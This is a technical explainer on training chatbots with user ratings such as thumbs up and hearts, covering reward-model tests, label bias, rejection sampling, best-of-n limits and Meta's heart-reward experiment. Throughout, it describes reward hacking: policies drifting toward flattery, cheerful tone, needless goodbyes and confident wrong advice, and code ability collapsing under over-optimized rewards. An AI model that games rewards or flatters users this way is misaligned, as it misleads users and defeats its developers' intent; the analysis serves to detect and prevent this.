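When a policy writes more than two replies to each prompt, engineers can measure how well the scores rank the whole group. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) does this for AI agents that grade their own attempts at a task. For each group of attempts, it reports the grades' rank correlation with the true reward and how often the grades put an attempt on the wrong side of the group's average. The second measure matters because many reinforcement learning methods make above-average attempts more likely and below-average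 ones less likely. Over 100 groups, the self-grades had an average correlation of 0.68 and put 20% of attempts on the wrong side. When the grading took into account a user's feedback on one live attempt at the same task, these figures improved to 0.82 and 14%. Corrupted feedback brought no improvement, so the gain came from the content of the user's feedback.

Test data should also be newer than the training data. One of Nie and colleagues' preference models was 72.5% accurate on test data from the same period as its training data, but only 57.2% accurate on the batch collected the following month. If a model trained on ratings loses accuracy as quickly, testing it on randomly held-out conversations from the same weeks as its training data will make it look much more accurate than it is on newer conversations.

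### Meta's heart-reaction model

Han and colleagues tested their heart model on 5,000 conversations from after the training period, where it reached an AUROC of 0.85. Its calibration curves looked reasonable, and its scores correlated only weakly with reply length (0.10).

The model predicts hearts with an AUROC of 0.85, but it may do so from the conversation history rather than the replies. Hearts are much more common in emotional conversations and at goodbyes, which are often recognizable before the chatbot answers. Han and colleagues don't report the AUROC of a model that receives only the history. If it were 0.80, the replies would have added little.

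A second test avoids this problem. The team had ten versions of the chatbot, none of them directly optimized for hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. They compared the heart model's average score for each version with the change in hearts that version had produced in a live A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. Because all the versions answered the same prompts, a model that ignored the replies would have given them identical averages. So the heart model's scores must depend on something in the replies that also affects how many hearts users give.

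Ten versions is a small sample. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.80 to 0.99, but the real uncertainty is larger because successive versions of one chatbot usually share much of their training. For normally distributed values, a correlation of 0.95 means that the score ranks two randomly chosen versions correctly about 90% of the time. At 0.80, it would be about 80%. Most of the errors would be between closely matched versions, which are the ones a team is most likely to be choosing between before a release.

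The high correlation could also come from a single trait. If some versions were friendlier than others and users gave friendly versions more hearts, a model that measured only friendliness would do very well on this test. Han and colleagues warn that the score mainly captures positive tone. They recommend using it in release decisions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. They found similarly high correlations for several other user signals, but caution that long-term ones such as retention are much harder to predict.

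These ten versions also can't show what happens when a policy is trained on the score, because training will push it toward replies unlike those the earlier versions wrote. In Meta's later live tests, models trained this way received more hearts but also said more unnecessary goodbyes.

The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies. This is somewhat surprising, because the team found many factual answers among the replies with hearts, and users seemed to think those answers were correct. But a user who believes a wrong answer will give it a heart just as readily. If one tenant likes a letter giving one month's notice and another likes a letter giving three, both letters count as positive examples, regardless of how much notice their leases require. A larger language model might know more about tenancy law, but training on these labels would do little to make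 it use that knowledge.

Filtering had barely improved the heart model's low scores for valid refusals, but Peng and colleagues got a large effect by correcting labels. They had a language model look for complaints about justified refusals, and corrected about 572 of 186,000 labels. On dangerous prompts, the smaller version of their model then preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. But it got worse on harmless prompts, where it preferred the helpful answer, the right choice, 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

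The contrast is consistent with Meta's bias coming mostly from counting unrated replies as negatives. Peng and colleagues dropped replies without clear feedback, so a few hundred complaints could determine how their model treated refusals. In either case, engineers should test refusals of dangerous requests separately from answers to harmless ones, because a correction can easily overshoot.

### Conversation type and mood as shortcuts

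Nie and colleagues' models of user signals had two such shortcuts, the type of conversation and the user's mood in earlier turns. When the score is used to choose between replies to one prompt, b(x) is the same for all of them, so the choice depends entirely on q. The shortcuts can still harm that choice, because a model that has lowered its loss mostly through b may have learned only a weak and noisy q.

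The shortcuts can also affect q directly, because the model recognizes the type of conversation from the whole text, including the reply. If romantic role-play has a high share of thumbs up, an affectionate answer to a request for an image may look a little more like role-play and score higher. The difference between types of conversation would then affect which reply the model prefers, so it wouldn't cancel when replies are compared. Nie and colleagues don't report measuring this, but it is a likely way for such a model to reward the wrong thing.

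A user's mood can skew the reward model's scores in much the same way. If the tenant has already thanked the chatbot twice for clear explanations, a reply that opens with "I'm so glad this is helping!" repeats the evidence of her good mood and may score higher without being more useful.

Engineers can edit conversations to test whether a reward model is scoring the user's mood rather than the reply. They first replace the user's thanks with a neutral message, keep the reply, and note how much the score changes. Then they restore the thanks and replace the reply with an irrelevant one. If the first edit changes the score more than the second, the score mostly reflects the user's mood.

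### Removing what the conversation predicts

The most direct remedy is to balance the labels within each type of conversation. In the example with stories and coding, engineers could keep all 10 disliked stories and a random 10 of the 90 liked ones. The type would then no longer predict the label, but the team would lose 80 of its 100 rated stories. Nie and colleagues use stratified sampling for a different purpose, to control how much of the data comes from each type of use. A data set can have the right amount of role-play and still have a much higher share of thumbs up in role-play than elsewhere.

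Jung and colleagues keep all the data and change the weights. They train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the label is a thumbs up, then multiply the loss for each thumbs down by the predicted odds of a thumbs up. For stories the odds are 90 to 10, so each disliked story counts nine times, and 10 disliked stories weigh as much as 90 liked ones. For coding the odds are even, so the weights stay at 1. If the classifier also receives the earlier turns, this should reduce the effect of mood.

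They tested the weights on simulated ratings, training a policy directly on the labels instead of fitting a separate reward model. In one experiment, many of the thumbs up came from one collection of prompts and many of the thumbs down from a second. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both a liked and a disliked reply, training without the weights made the policy worse than its starting point on the second collection, while training with them improved it.

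In a second experiment, they labelled replies by GPT-3.5 Turbo as liked only if they had the top score for helpfulness. A small model trained on these labels with plain cross-entropy beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's own replies in 12.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Weighting raised this to 14.8%, and adding a second technique, which centres the scores between the averages for liked and disliked replies, raised it to 16.2%. The gains are modest and the labels artificial, but the first experiment suggests that the imbalance can do real damage.

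The weights become unstable when dislikes are very rare. In a type of conversation where 99% of ratings are thumbs up, each thumbs down counts as much as 99 thumbs up, so a few users who clicked as a joke could change what the model learns. Engineers can cap the weights, but this leaves some imbalance.

Engineers can also give each type its own baseline. They set b to the log-odds of a thumbs up for that type, which is 2.2 for stories and 0 for coding, and hold it fixed while the model learns q. Knowing the type then doesn't help the model predict ratings any further, and only q serves as the reward. The baseline has to be in place during training, because subtracting it afterwards makes scores from different types more comparable but can't supply what the model failed to learn about replies. A more thorough version first fits b on the full history and then freezes it, which would also account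 for mood. Neither Meta team reports trying such baselines on its ratings.

Balancing, weights and baselines all remove real information along with the bias. If coding replies get more thumbs down because the chatbot codes badly, the team needs to know that, so it should keep the raw rates for monitoring and use the adjusted score only for choosing between replies.

Users also rate differently, and some click thumbs up on nearly everything. Drawing the data from more people reduces the effect of any one person's habits. Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the models trained on data from more users consistently ranked replies better.

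A provider that pays annotators can also collect paired preferences on prompts from its own traffic, which removes b by construction. Nie and colleagues based their reward mainly on a preference model of this kind and used models of user signals as a supplement. They did this because they could control the quality of the annotators' data, while the clicks stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

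## Filtering logged replies and rejection sampling

The simplest way to train on user ratings is to fine-tune the policy only on the replies that users liked. This method doesn't need a ratings model.

### Fine-tuning on liked replies

Supervised fine-tuning makes each liked reply y to a prompt x more probable by moving the policy's weights along the gradient ∇ log π(y|x). REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, has the policy write a reply, observes a reward R and moves the weights along

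$$R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

If the reward R is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 otherwise, each liked reply contributes exactly its fine-tuning gradient and all other replies contribute nothing. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) generalizes this with a single formula for several training methods, which differ only in where the replies come from and in the coefficient on the gradient. A team that filters its log for thumbs up is therefore doing a form of reinforcement learning with the click as the reward.

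The two are identical only while the policy is still the model that wrote the logged replies. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that fine-tuning on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward. If μ is the model that wrote the log, the bound follows from the fact that any positive number u is at least 1 + ln u:

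$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\,R\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[R\left(1+\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

The left side is the policy's expected reward, and fine-tuning on liked replies maximizes the right side. They are equal when π = μ, and the gap between them usually grows as training changes the policy.

A policy that learned to reproduce the liked replies perfectly would write each reply in proportion to its old probability times its thumbs-up rate. In the earlier example, reply B satisfied fewer readers than reply A but got a thumbs up from 1.8% of them, against 0.8% for A. If the old chatbot wrote both equally often in answer to the same question, B would make up 69% of the liked replies, and the new policy would write B 69% of the time, up from 50%.

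Fine-tuning also trains the model to imitate everything in a liked reply. In the tenant's case, that includes the claim that one month's notice is enough. The filter is weak as well, since BlenderBot 3's liked messages were only slightly better than its unrated ones.

### Uses for disliked replies

Filtering for thumbs up discards the thumbs-down ratings, which were more informative about quality on BlenderBot 3. Training could use them by giving disliked replies a reward of −1, but Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why this can wreck the model. Each time training halves the probability of a disliked reply, the objective improves by another 0.69, without limit. A model training on its own replies would stop producing a reply once it became improbable, but a fixed log keeps the reply in the training data, so training keeps lowering its probability.

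Their method multiplies each negative update by π(y|x)/μ(y|x), capped at 1. When the policy is a tenth as likely to write a reply as the original model was, the update counts a tenth as much. To compute the ratio, engineers need to know which model wrote the reply, which is another use for the version number in the log. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), which infers feedback from conversations with users, also scales down negative examples in its reinforcement learning variant.

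Le Roux and colleagues tested their method on maths problems, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Thumbs-down ratings are much less reliable, as the crowdworkers' verdicts on BlenderBot 3 showed, so training against every reply that received one would also teach the model to avoid many good replies. It seems safer to treat a thumbs down as a sign that the prompt may need a better answer.

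Nie and colleagues have annotators rewrite poor replies according to guidelines. The annotators also rewrite replies that break the instructions for an AI character. The share of replies that broke such instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 of the model to 5.8% in version 8. The researchers credit the annotators' labels and edits for the drop, though much else changed between those versions.

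A model can do the rewriting if the user has explained what was wrong. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) describes a "reply corrector" that wrote 60 candidate corrections for each bad reply, and a classifier that picked the one most likely to satisfy the user. The classifier approved at least one candidate for 16,893 of 16,989 bad replies. This is weak evidence that the corrections were good, because the classifier had up to 60 chances per reply to approve a bad one. If it wrongly approved 5% of bad candidates, independently, it would approve at least one of 60 bad candidates 95% of the time.

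Engineers can also discard the reply, have the model answer the prompt several times, and keep the best answer. Nie and colleagues' model kept answering Hindi speakers in English, so they built training examples from these failures in live traffic. These examples, together with extra preference pairs to correct the reward model's bias towards English, cut the failure rate from 75% to 1.5% on a hard test set.

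Annotators can compare a disliked reply with an alternative, which turns an unpaired rating into a paired preference. They can also discard thumbs-down ratings that users gave to justified refusals.

### Rejection sampling at Meta

A log usually contains one reply to each prompt, and filtering can only keep it or drop it. Rejection sampling generates new replies and trains on the best. Lambert calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in this area, so it helps that Nie and colleagues published their procedure:

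1. Take prompts from recent user traffic, after the privacy filters and quotas. A prompt includes the character's description and the conversation so far.
2. For each prompt, choose the most suitable model from a pool. The pool includes models with 405 billion parameters, which Meta trains alongside the 70-billion-parameter models it deploys.
3. Have that model write k candidate replies.
4. Score the candidates with the reward model and find the highest score.
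5. If that score reaches a threshold τ, add the prompt and the winning reply to the training set. Otherwise drop the prompt.
6. Fine-tune on the winners, mixed with safety data, examples of tool use, fixes for known failures and Llama 3.1's general post-training data.

The team rebuilds this training set for every new version of the model so that the prompts stay close to what users currently send. It also compares accepted and rejected candidates for length, emojis and stock phrases such as "I feel like...", to check that the reward model's scores don't depend mainly on style.

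This procedure would use the tenant's question as a prompt. Her thumbs up would affect it only indirectly, as one of many ratings used to fit the thumbs-up model.

The threshold τ has to be chosen carefully because it compares scores across prompts. Nie and colleagues' preference model gave lower scores to longer conversations, so a single threshold would drop more of them, even when the best candidate was excellent. Engineers could set a separate threshold for each type and length of conversation, or require the best candidate to beat the average for the same prompt by some margin.

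### Thumbs up as an extra score

Meta's team ranks candidate replies mainly by the preference model's score and adds scores from two models of user behaviour, one predicting a thumbs up and the other predicting whether the user will continue the chat. The team doesn't use these two models in reinforcement learning because they have biases that a policy could exploit, such as higher scores for flattery, and because version 12 had already failed after over-optimizing its reward.

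Rejection sampling can only choose among the k candidates, so even with a bias towards flattery, it cannot select a flattering reply if none of them flatters the user. Reinforcement learning, however, can gradually move the policy towards replies it would almost never have produced before.

The effect of the extra scores depends on their weight. Suppose the preference model gives 1.8 to a reply that asks the tenant to check her lease and 1.6 to the confident letter, while the thumbs-up model predicts a 50% chance of a click for the first and 70% for the second. If engineers add half the predicted probability, the totals are 2.05 and 1.95, and the first reply ranks higher. If they add twice the probability, the totals are 2.8 and 3.0, and the letter ranks higher. With a small weight, the thumbs-up prediction changes the ranking only between replies that annotators would find about equally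 good.

Another advantage of picking the best candidate is that only the order of the scores matters, as Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND*. A reply that wins because the reward model wildly overrates it has no more effect on training than one that wins narrowly. They conjecture that this makes the method harder to exploit. The protection is weaker when engineers add several scores together, because one extreme score can outweigh the others. Adding predicted probabilities instead of log-odds helps, since a probability can't exceed 1.

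Meta's caution seems sensible, but Nie and colleagues don't report an A/B test comparing the thumbs-up model's use in reinforcement learning with its use in ranking. They call how to use such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

### How far one round moves the policy

The pressure from picking the best of n replies has a simple upper limit. Rank all the replies the policy might write to a prompt by score, and let u be the share that score lower than a given reply. For a random reply, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n replies, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of a reply at rank u by that amount. The KL divergence from the original policy is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

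$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step follows because ln u averages −1/n among winners. For n = 4, the result is 1.39 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural).

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is close to the true value only when the policy rarely writes the same reply twice. If the policy can write only two replies and they are equally likely, the best of four samples is the better reply 15 times in 16. The KL divergence is then 0.46, and drawing more samples can't raise it above 0.69.

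| Samples (n) | Upper bound on KL, in nats | Largest possible increase in a reply's probability | Highest win rate against the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 2 times | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 times | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16 times | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 64 times | 98% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 1,024 times | 99.9% |

The limit on how much a reply's probability can increase is probably the easiest to use. Suppose the policy writes an extremely flattering reply once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model scores it above every other reply. After one round with n = 4, a policy that reproduces the top-scoring replies will write it about four times in a thousand.

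These limits hold only if engineers keep every winner, and a strict threshold can let the new policy exceed them. If only the flattering reply, which the policy writes one time in a thousand, reaches τ, about four prompts in a thousand will produce a winner and the rest will be dropped. Every training example for that kind of prompt will then contain the flattering reply, and the new policy may write it most of the time. Engineers should therefore track the share of prompts that the threshold drops for each type of conversation. The limits also don't apply when a larger model writes the candidates, as at Meta, because the policy is imitating replies that it might never have written itself.

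### Why repeated rounds remove the limit

The next round starts from a policy that already produces the previous round's winners, so two rounds of taking the best of 4 are equivalent to taking the best of 16 from the original policy. As Sessa and colleagues note, M rounds with n samples each are equivalent to one round with nᴹ samples, so five rounds with n = 4 amount to taking the best of 1,024. The flattering reply that started at one in a thousand would make up about 6% of replies after three rounds and 64% after five.

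This calculation assumes that the policy copies the winners perfectly and that the reward model stays the same. Meta collects new annotations and retrains its reward model between versions, so a quirk of one reward model may not last. But a preference that users or annotators have, such as a liking for praise, will survive the retraining. Meta also starts each fine-tuning run from the same Llama 3.1 checkpoint, but this doesn't fully reset the process if the candidates come from models trained in earlier rounds.

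Training repeatedly on liked replies has the same effect without a reward model. Reply B, which satisfied fewer readers but got more clicks, rose from 50% to 69% of replies in one round. It would reach 84% after a second round and 92% after a third.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed what happens when each new model trains on the outputs users chose from the previous one. Their motivating example was image generators such as Midjourney, where users pick one of four pictures. With many candidates per choice, t rounds of this lead to the same model as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β = 1/t, so ten rounds would correspond to β = 0.1. As the rounds continue, the reward approaches the highest level the first model could reach, the differences in reward between outputs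 vanish, and the model loses diversity.

Mixing in data from a fixed reference model at every round keeps the drift bounded, according to the same analysis. The Llama 3.1 data in Meta's training mix may have a similar effect, though it isn't made up of reference replies to the same prompts. The proofs for pure retraining assume a model that can fit any distribution perfectly, and the experiments used toy data and small images. These results are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its speed in a chatbot.

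They also assume that users' preferences stay fixed and that their choices reflect them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) cites work by Wei and Zhang showing that noisy or manipulated choices can lead the process systematically away from what users prefer. It then studies what happens when the model's outputs change those preferences. If people come to expect warm, wordy answers, their later clicks will seem to confirm that training went in the right direction.

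### Chai's reward model for choosing replies

In 2023, Chai used best-of-n selection on a large scale without training the chat model on the selected replies. Its chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. The chatbot generated four replies to each user message, a reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one.

The reward model learned mostly from labels that Chai derived automatically from what users did. One label recorded whether the user continued the conversation, and another recorded whether the user pressed the button that makes the chatbot try again, which Chai counted as a sign of dissatisfaction. Such signals were far more common than ratings. Chai Research reported that, of 70 million replies a day, users retried about 20% (14 million) and gave star ratings to about 1% (700,000).

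To test a reward model, Chai randomly assigned users either to the chatbot alone or to the same chatbot with the reward model choosing its replies. It compared the average length of their conversations over at least twelve hours. The most promising reward models went through a longer test, with at least 10,000 new users in each group, which measured how many were still using the app on day 30. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* gives these results for one 30-day test, relative to the chatbot alone:

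| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The percentages are relative, so if 10% of users would have returned on day 30 anyway, an increase of 30.3% means about 13% did. Still, these are large effects for a method that shifts the distribution of replies by at most 0.64 nats and doesn't change the chat model's weights. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but Chai stayed with four because more samples cost more and made users wait longer. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

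Neither metric measures task success. Under the first label, a complete and correct answer counts as a failure if the tenant reads it and leaves without replying, while an unclear answer that makes her ask three more questions counts as a success. She might also return on day 30 because the chatbot's advice got her into a dispute with her landlord. For an app that people use for company and role-play, engagement is closer to what users came for, but even there the two metrics disagreed. The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so a team relying on the quicker test, conversation length, would have picked the worst model for retention.

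## Reinforcement learning with a ratings reward beside other rewards

Nie and colleagues didn't use their thumbs-up model in reinforcement learning, but another team at Meta, Han and colleagues, trained a chatbot on their heart model together with a helpfulness reward and a safety reward. They then tested the chatbot on live users, who left more hearts. However, its helpfulness score fell, and it began saying goodbye often.

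### How an extra reward changes the winner

The simplest way to combine rewards is a weighted sum, as when ranking candidates for rejection sampling. In the tenant example, the two replies now have three rewards, each rescaled to a range of 0 to 1. Helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3.

| | Asks her to check the lease | Confident letter |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.90 |
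| Heart score | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Total without hearts | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Total with a heart weight of 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Total with a heart weight of 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

At a heart weight of 0.3, the letter wins. The winner changes at a weight of 0.175, where the letter's lead of 0.40 in hearts, multiplied by the weight, equals its deficit of 0.07 in helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness and safety models still score both replies exactly as before, so a team that only checked whether its helpfulness model was still accurate would find nothing wrong.

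The weights are meaningful only if the rewards have similar scales. Han and colleagues' helpfulness scores averaged about 1.5 and their heart scores about 0.02. In a plain sum of those raw numbers, the largest rise in heart score they achieved would be worth 0.002 at a weight of 0.3, and a drop of 0.003 in helpfulness would cancel it. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a model to judge other models' answers, deals with this by normalizing each reward within the group of outputs for the same prompt:

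$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mathrm{mean}(R_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_k)}, \qquad A = \sum_k w_k A_k$$

When clicks are rare, normalizing exaggerates tiny differences. If four replies have probabilities of getting a heart between 2.0% and 2.3%, normalizing gives those differences as much weight as the gap between a good answer and a useless one.

### Separate prompts for each reward

Han and colleagues used a different reward model for each type of prompt instead of adding up several models' scores for each reply. They adapted this method from *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), which separates prompts by task because one set of weights rarely suits them all. For example, a reward made of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work for ordinary questions but lead to risky answers to dangerous ones. In Meta's experiment, the safety model scored replies to adversarial prompts, the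 helpfulness model scored replies to instructions and reasoning problems, and the heart model scored replies to prompts from real traffic.

In the original framework, the version of the training algorithm that Han and colleagues chose works like this:

1. The policy writes several replies to a prompt. Meta's team used four.
2. The algorithm drops replies that break a constraint, such as a factual error caught by a judge model. It also drops replies for which the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) exceeds a limit.
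3. The task's reward model picks the best of the remaining replies.
4. The policy trains on that reply. The update counts for more if the reply clearly beats a baseline reply ȳ to the same prompt, according to σ(r(x,y) − r(x,ȳ)).

As with paired preferences, the subtraction in step 4 cancels whatever the conversation alone adds to the score. The algorithm applies the weights last, multiplying each task's update by its weight and adding the results.

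So on the heart prompts, the heart model alone determines which reply training favors. Lowering its weight from 0.3 to 0.1 makes each update smaller but doesn't change which reply is favored. If the tenant's question were a heart prompt, training would favor the letter at any weight above zero, and the helpfulness reward could counteract that only through what the policy learned on other prompts.

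### Meta's test of three heart weights

Han and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained to follow instructions. They trained three versions that differed only in the heart weight, each for roughly 10,000 steps with 128 examples per step. Each run took one to two days on 256 H100 GPUs. They then randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

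| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per message, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

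The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model is a Bradley-Terry model, whose scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave its predicted preferences unchanged but shrink the 16% drop to about 2%. The difference between two scores is easier to interpret, because σ converts it into a probability of winning. If the gap were the same on every prompt, the aggressive version's replies would be predicted to beat the baseline's about 44% of the time, and the moderate version's about 48% of the time. By this measure, the moderate version was almost as helpful as the baseline, and the aggressive version was noticeably worse.

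Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in both versions. It's hard to tell whether that is more than noise without knowing the number of test prompts, but the team found that the heart and safety rewards generally conflicted.

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which also had the most hearts in the training data. Both heart-trained versions ended replies with roughly half as many follow-up questions. Many of those questions, such as "How can I help you further?", were probably unnecessary, but some weren't. When a user said their day was going badly, the baseline asked what was on their mind. The reply with the higher heart score left out that question and offered encouragement and a list of resources.

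### Where the goodbyes came from

Users of Meta AI often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. By then the chatbot has usually said goodbye too, so the heart is attached to a farewell message. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message. Nie and colleagues found that users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, around phrases such as "have a good night".

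A farewell does predict a heart, because it suggests that the conversation went well and that the user is about to leave, and both make a heart more likely. But a policy that writes "bye" earlier doesn't improve the conversation. One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row, mostly when the user's message was unclear or gibberish.

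The word "bye" explains little of the increase in hearts. The aggressive version used it in about 2.1% more of its replies than the baseline. Even if each of these replies earned twice the average number of hearts, the total would rise by only about 2%, while Han and colleagues measured a 28% increase. Other farewells would add something, but most of the gain presumably came from the warmer tone. Filtering out "bye" would therefore remove the most embarrassing effect of the heart reward but leave most of what it had changed.

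The KL penalty is also poorly suited to stopping a habit like this. For the share of replies containing "bye" to rise from 0.72% to 2.8%, the policy needs to move away from the baseline by only

$$0.028\,\ln\frac{0.028}{0.0072} + 0.972\,\ln\frac{0.972}{0.9928} \approx 0.017 \text{ nats}$$

A single round of picking the best of four replies can increase the model's KL divergence from its starting point by up to 0.64 nats. A limit on this divergence tight enough to prevent the goodbyes would also prevent almost all useful learning.

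### Testing the gain in hearts

Han and colleagues report p = 0.034 for the 9.7% gain. Their calculation assumes exactly a million prompts in each group and a baseline rate of 0.1%, which comes to 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,097 for the moderate version. If every prompt is an independent trial, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.999 + 1{,}097 \times 0.9989} \approx 46 \text{ hearts}$$

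The 95% interval is 97 ± 90 extra hearts, a gain of 0.7% to 18.7%. Allowing for the uncertainty in the baseline's 1,000 hearts raises the upper end to about 19.5%. For the aggressive version, the same method gives 18.7% to 37.4%.

But the prompts aren't independent, because Meta assigned users to the versions, and one user sends many prompts. Someone who likes leaving hearts will leave several, all for the same version. Suppose everyone who left a heart left exactly three. The baseline's 1,000 hearts would come from 333 people, and the variance of the total would be three times as large. The standard error would grow by a factor of √3, to 79 hearts, and the interval for the moderate version would run from a loss of 6% to a gain of 25%. The aggressive version's gain would still be clear, at 12% to 44%.

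Much less than this would make the smaller result statistically insignificant. A 17% increase in the variance would push p above 0.05, and if each user sent ten prompts, a correlation of about 0.02 between the outcomes of one user's prompts would cause that increase. The test also compared two versions with the same baseline, and a simple correction for that would require p below 0.025. However, the groups may have been larger than a million prompts, which would narrow the intervals, and the gain grew roughly in proportion to the weight, which suggests a real effect. A heart weight of 0.1 probably does produce more hearts, but the test on its own is weak evidence of how many more.

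The usual solution is to treat the user as the unit. Engineers can calculate each user's heart rate and then average over users, or keep the overall rate and estimate its error by resampling whole users. Nie and colleagues average their main engagement measure over the days of the test for each unit, then across the group. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), on suggested questions in a shopping app, reports one metric that counts each user once and another that counts repeat participation, and the error of the second needs to be estimated by resampling users.

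Even with perfect error bars, hearts per message could rise simply because there are fewer messages. Suppose users leave one heart in every hundred conversations, and each conversation contains ten chatbot replies. The rate is 0.1%. If the chatbot says goodbye sooner and conversations shrink to eight replies, the rate rises to 0.125%, a gain of 25% with no extra hearts. A version that asks half as many follow-up questions could plausibly have this effect. Han and colleagues report hearts per message, so their result can't rule this out, and a team repeating the experiment should also count hearts per user.

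### Smaller weights

The heart experiment tested only one way to limit the damage, a smaller weight on the ratings reward. Han and colleagues recommend trying several weights. They preferred the moderate version, which never repeated its goodbyes the way the aggressive version did.

However, the side effects didn't shrink in proportion to the benefit. The moderate version had about a third of the aggressive version's gain in hearts, with a little over a quarter of its loss in helpfulness. But it had over 60% of the increase in "bye" and about the same drop in follow-up questions. This is consistent with how the training works, since the heart model determines which responses win on its own prompts, whatever its weight. A team therefore can't find a safe weight from the helpfulness score alone.

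### A minimum helpfulness score

For future work, Han and colleagues suggest training the policy on the heart reward only when a reply's helpfulness score is high. They expect the helpfulness model to give a goodbye a high score when the user is leaving and a low score when it comes in reply to a greeting. In the tenant's example, a minimum helpfulness of 0.75 would rule out the letter, however many hearts it was predicted to get. With a weighted sum, though, enough predicted hearts can always make up for a worse answer.

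Engineers can apply the minimum to the average or to each reply. For the average, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{heart}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{help}}] \ge \theta$$

The standard method maximizes the weighted sum r_heart + λ r_help and adjusts λ during training. λ rises while average helpfulness is below the threshold θ and falls towards zero once helpfulness is above it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a simpler variant for safety, with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over its limit.

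If the minimum applies to the average score, very good answers to coding questions could make up for needless goodbyes elsewhere. A minimum for each reply prevents this, but it needs a threshold that makes sense for every prompt, and Bradley-Terry scores can shift from one prompt to the next. It would probably be better to require each reply to score at least as well as the reference model's reply to the same prompt.

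Nobody seems to have published a test that combines a helpfulness minimum with a reward learned from clicks. The closest evidence comes from *The Perfect Blend*. One of its five tasks, called engagement, used a classifier fitted to people's likes and dislikes. The classifier scored four replies to each of about 130,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt became a preference pair for training a reward model. Other tasks had hard constraints, such as requiring replies to coding problems to pass unit tests.

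Xu, Helenowski and colleagues compared this system with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single reward model trained on all the preference data. Both reached a predicted engagement of 0.81, up from 0.59. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems given here without worked examples, the ordinary method ended up solving 0.6% of the problems and the constrained one 76%. The two methods differ in several ways, so a second experiment, in which the team removed all the judges and changed nothing else, is more informative. Performance on programming problems began to collapse after about 180 of the 600 training steps.

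So constraints can prevent severe reward hacking without lowering predicted likes. But a unit test is a far better check than a helpfulness score. *ReCode* (2025) also counts a learned reward for good reasoning only if the code runs correctly, because adding the two rewards had encouraged reward hacking. A letter for the tenant can't be tested by running it. If annotators also like a confident letter, the helpfulness model will score it high enough to satisfy the constraint.

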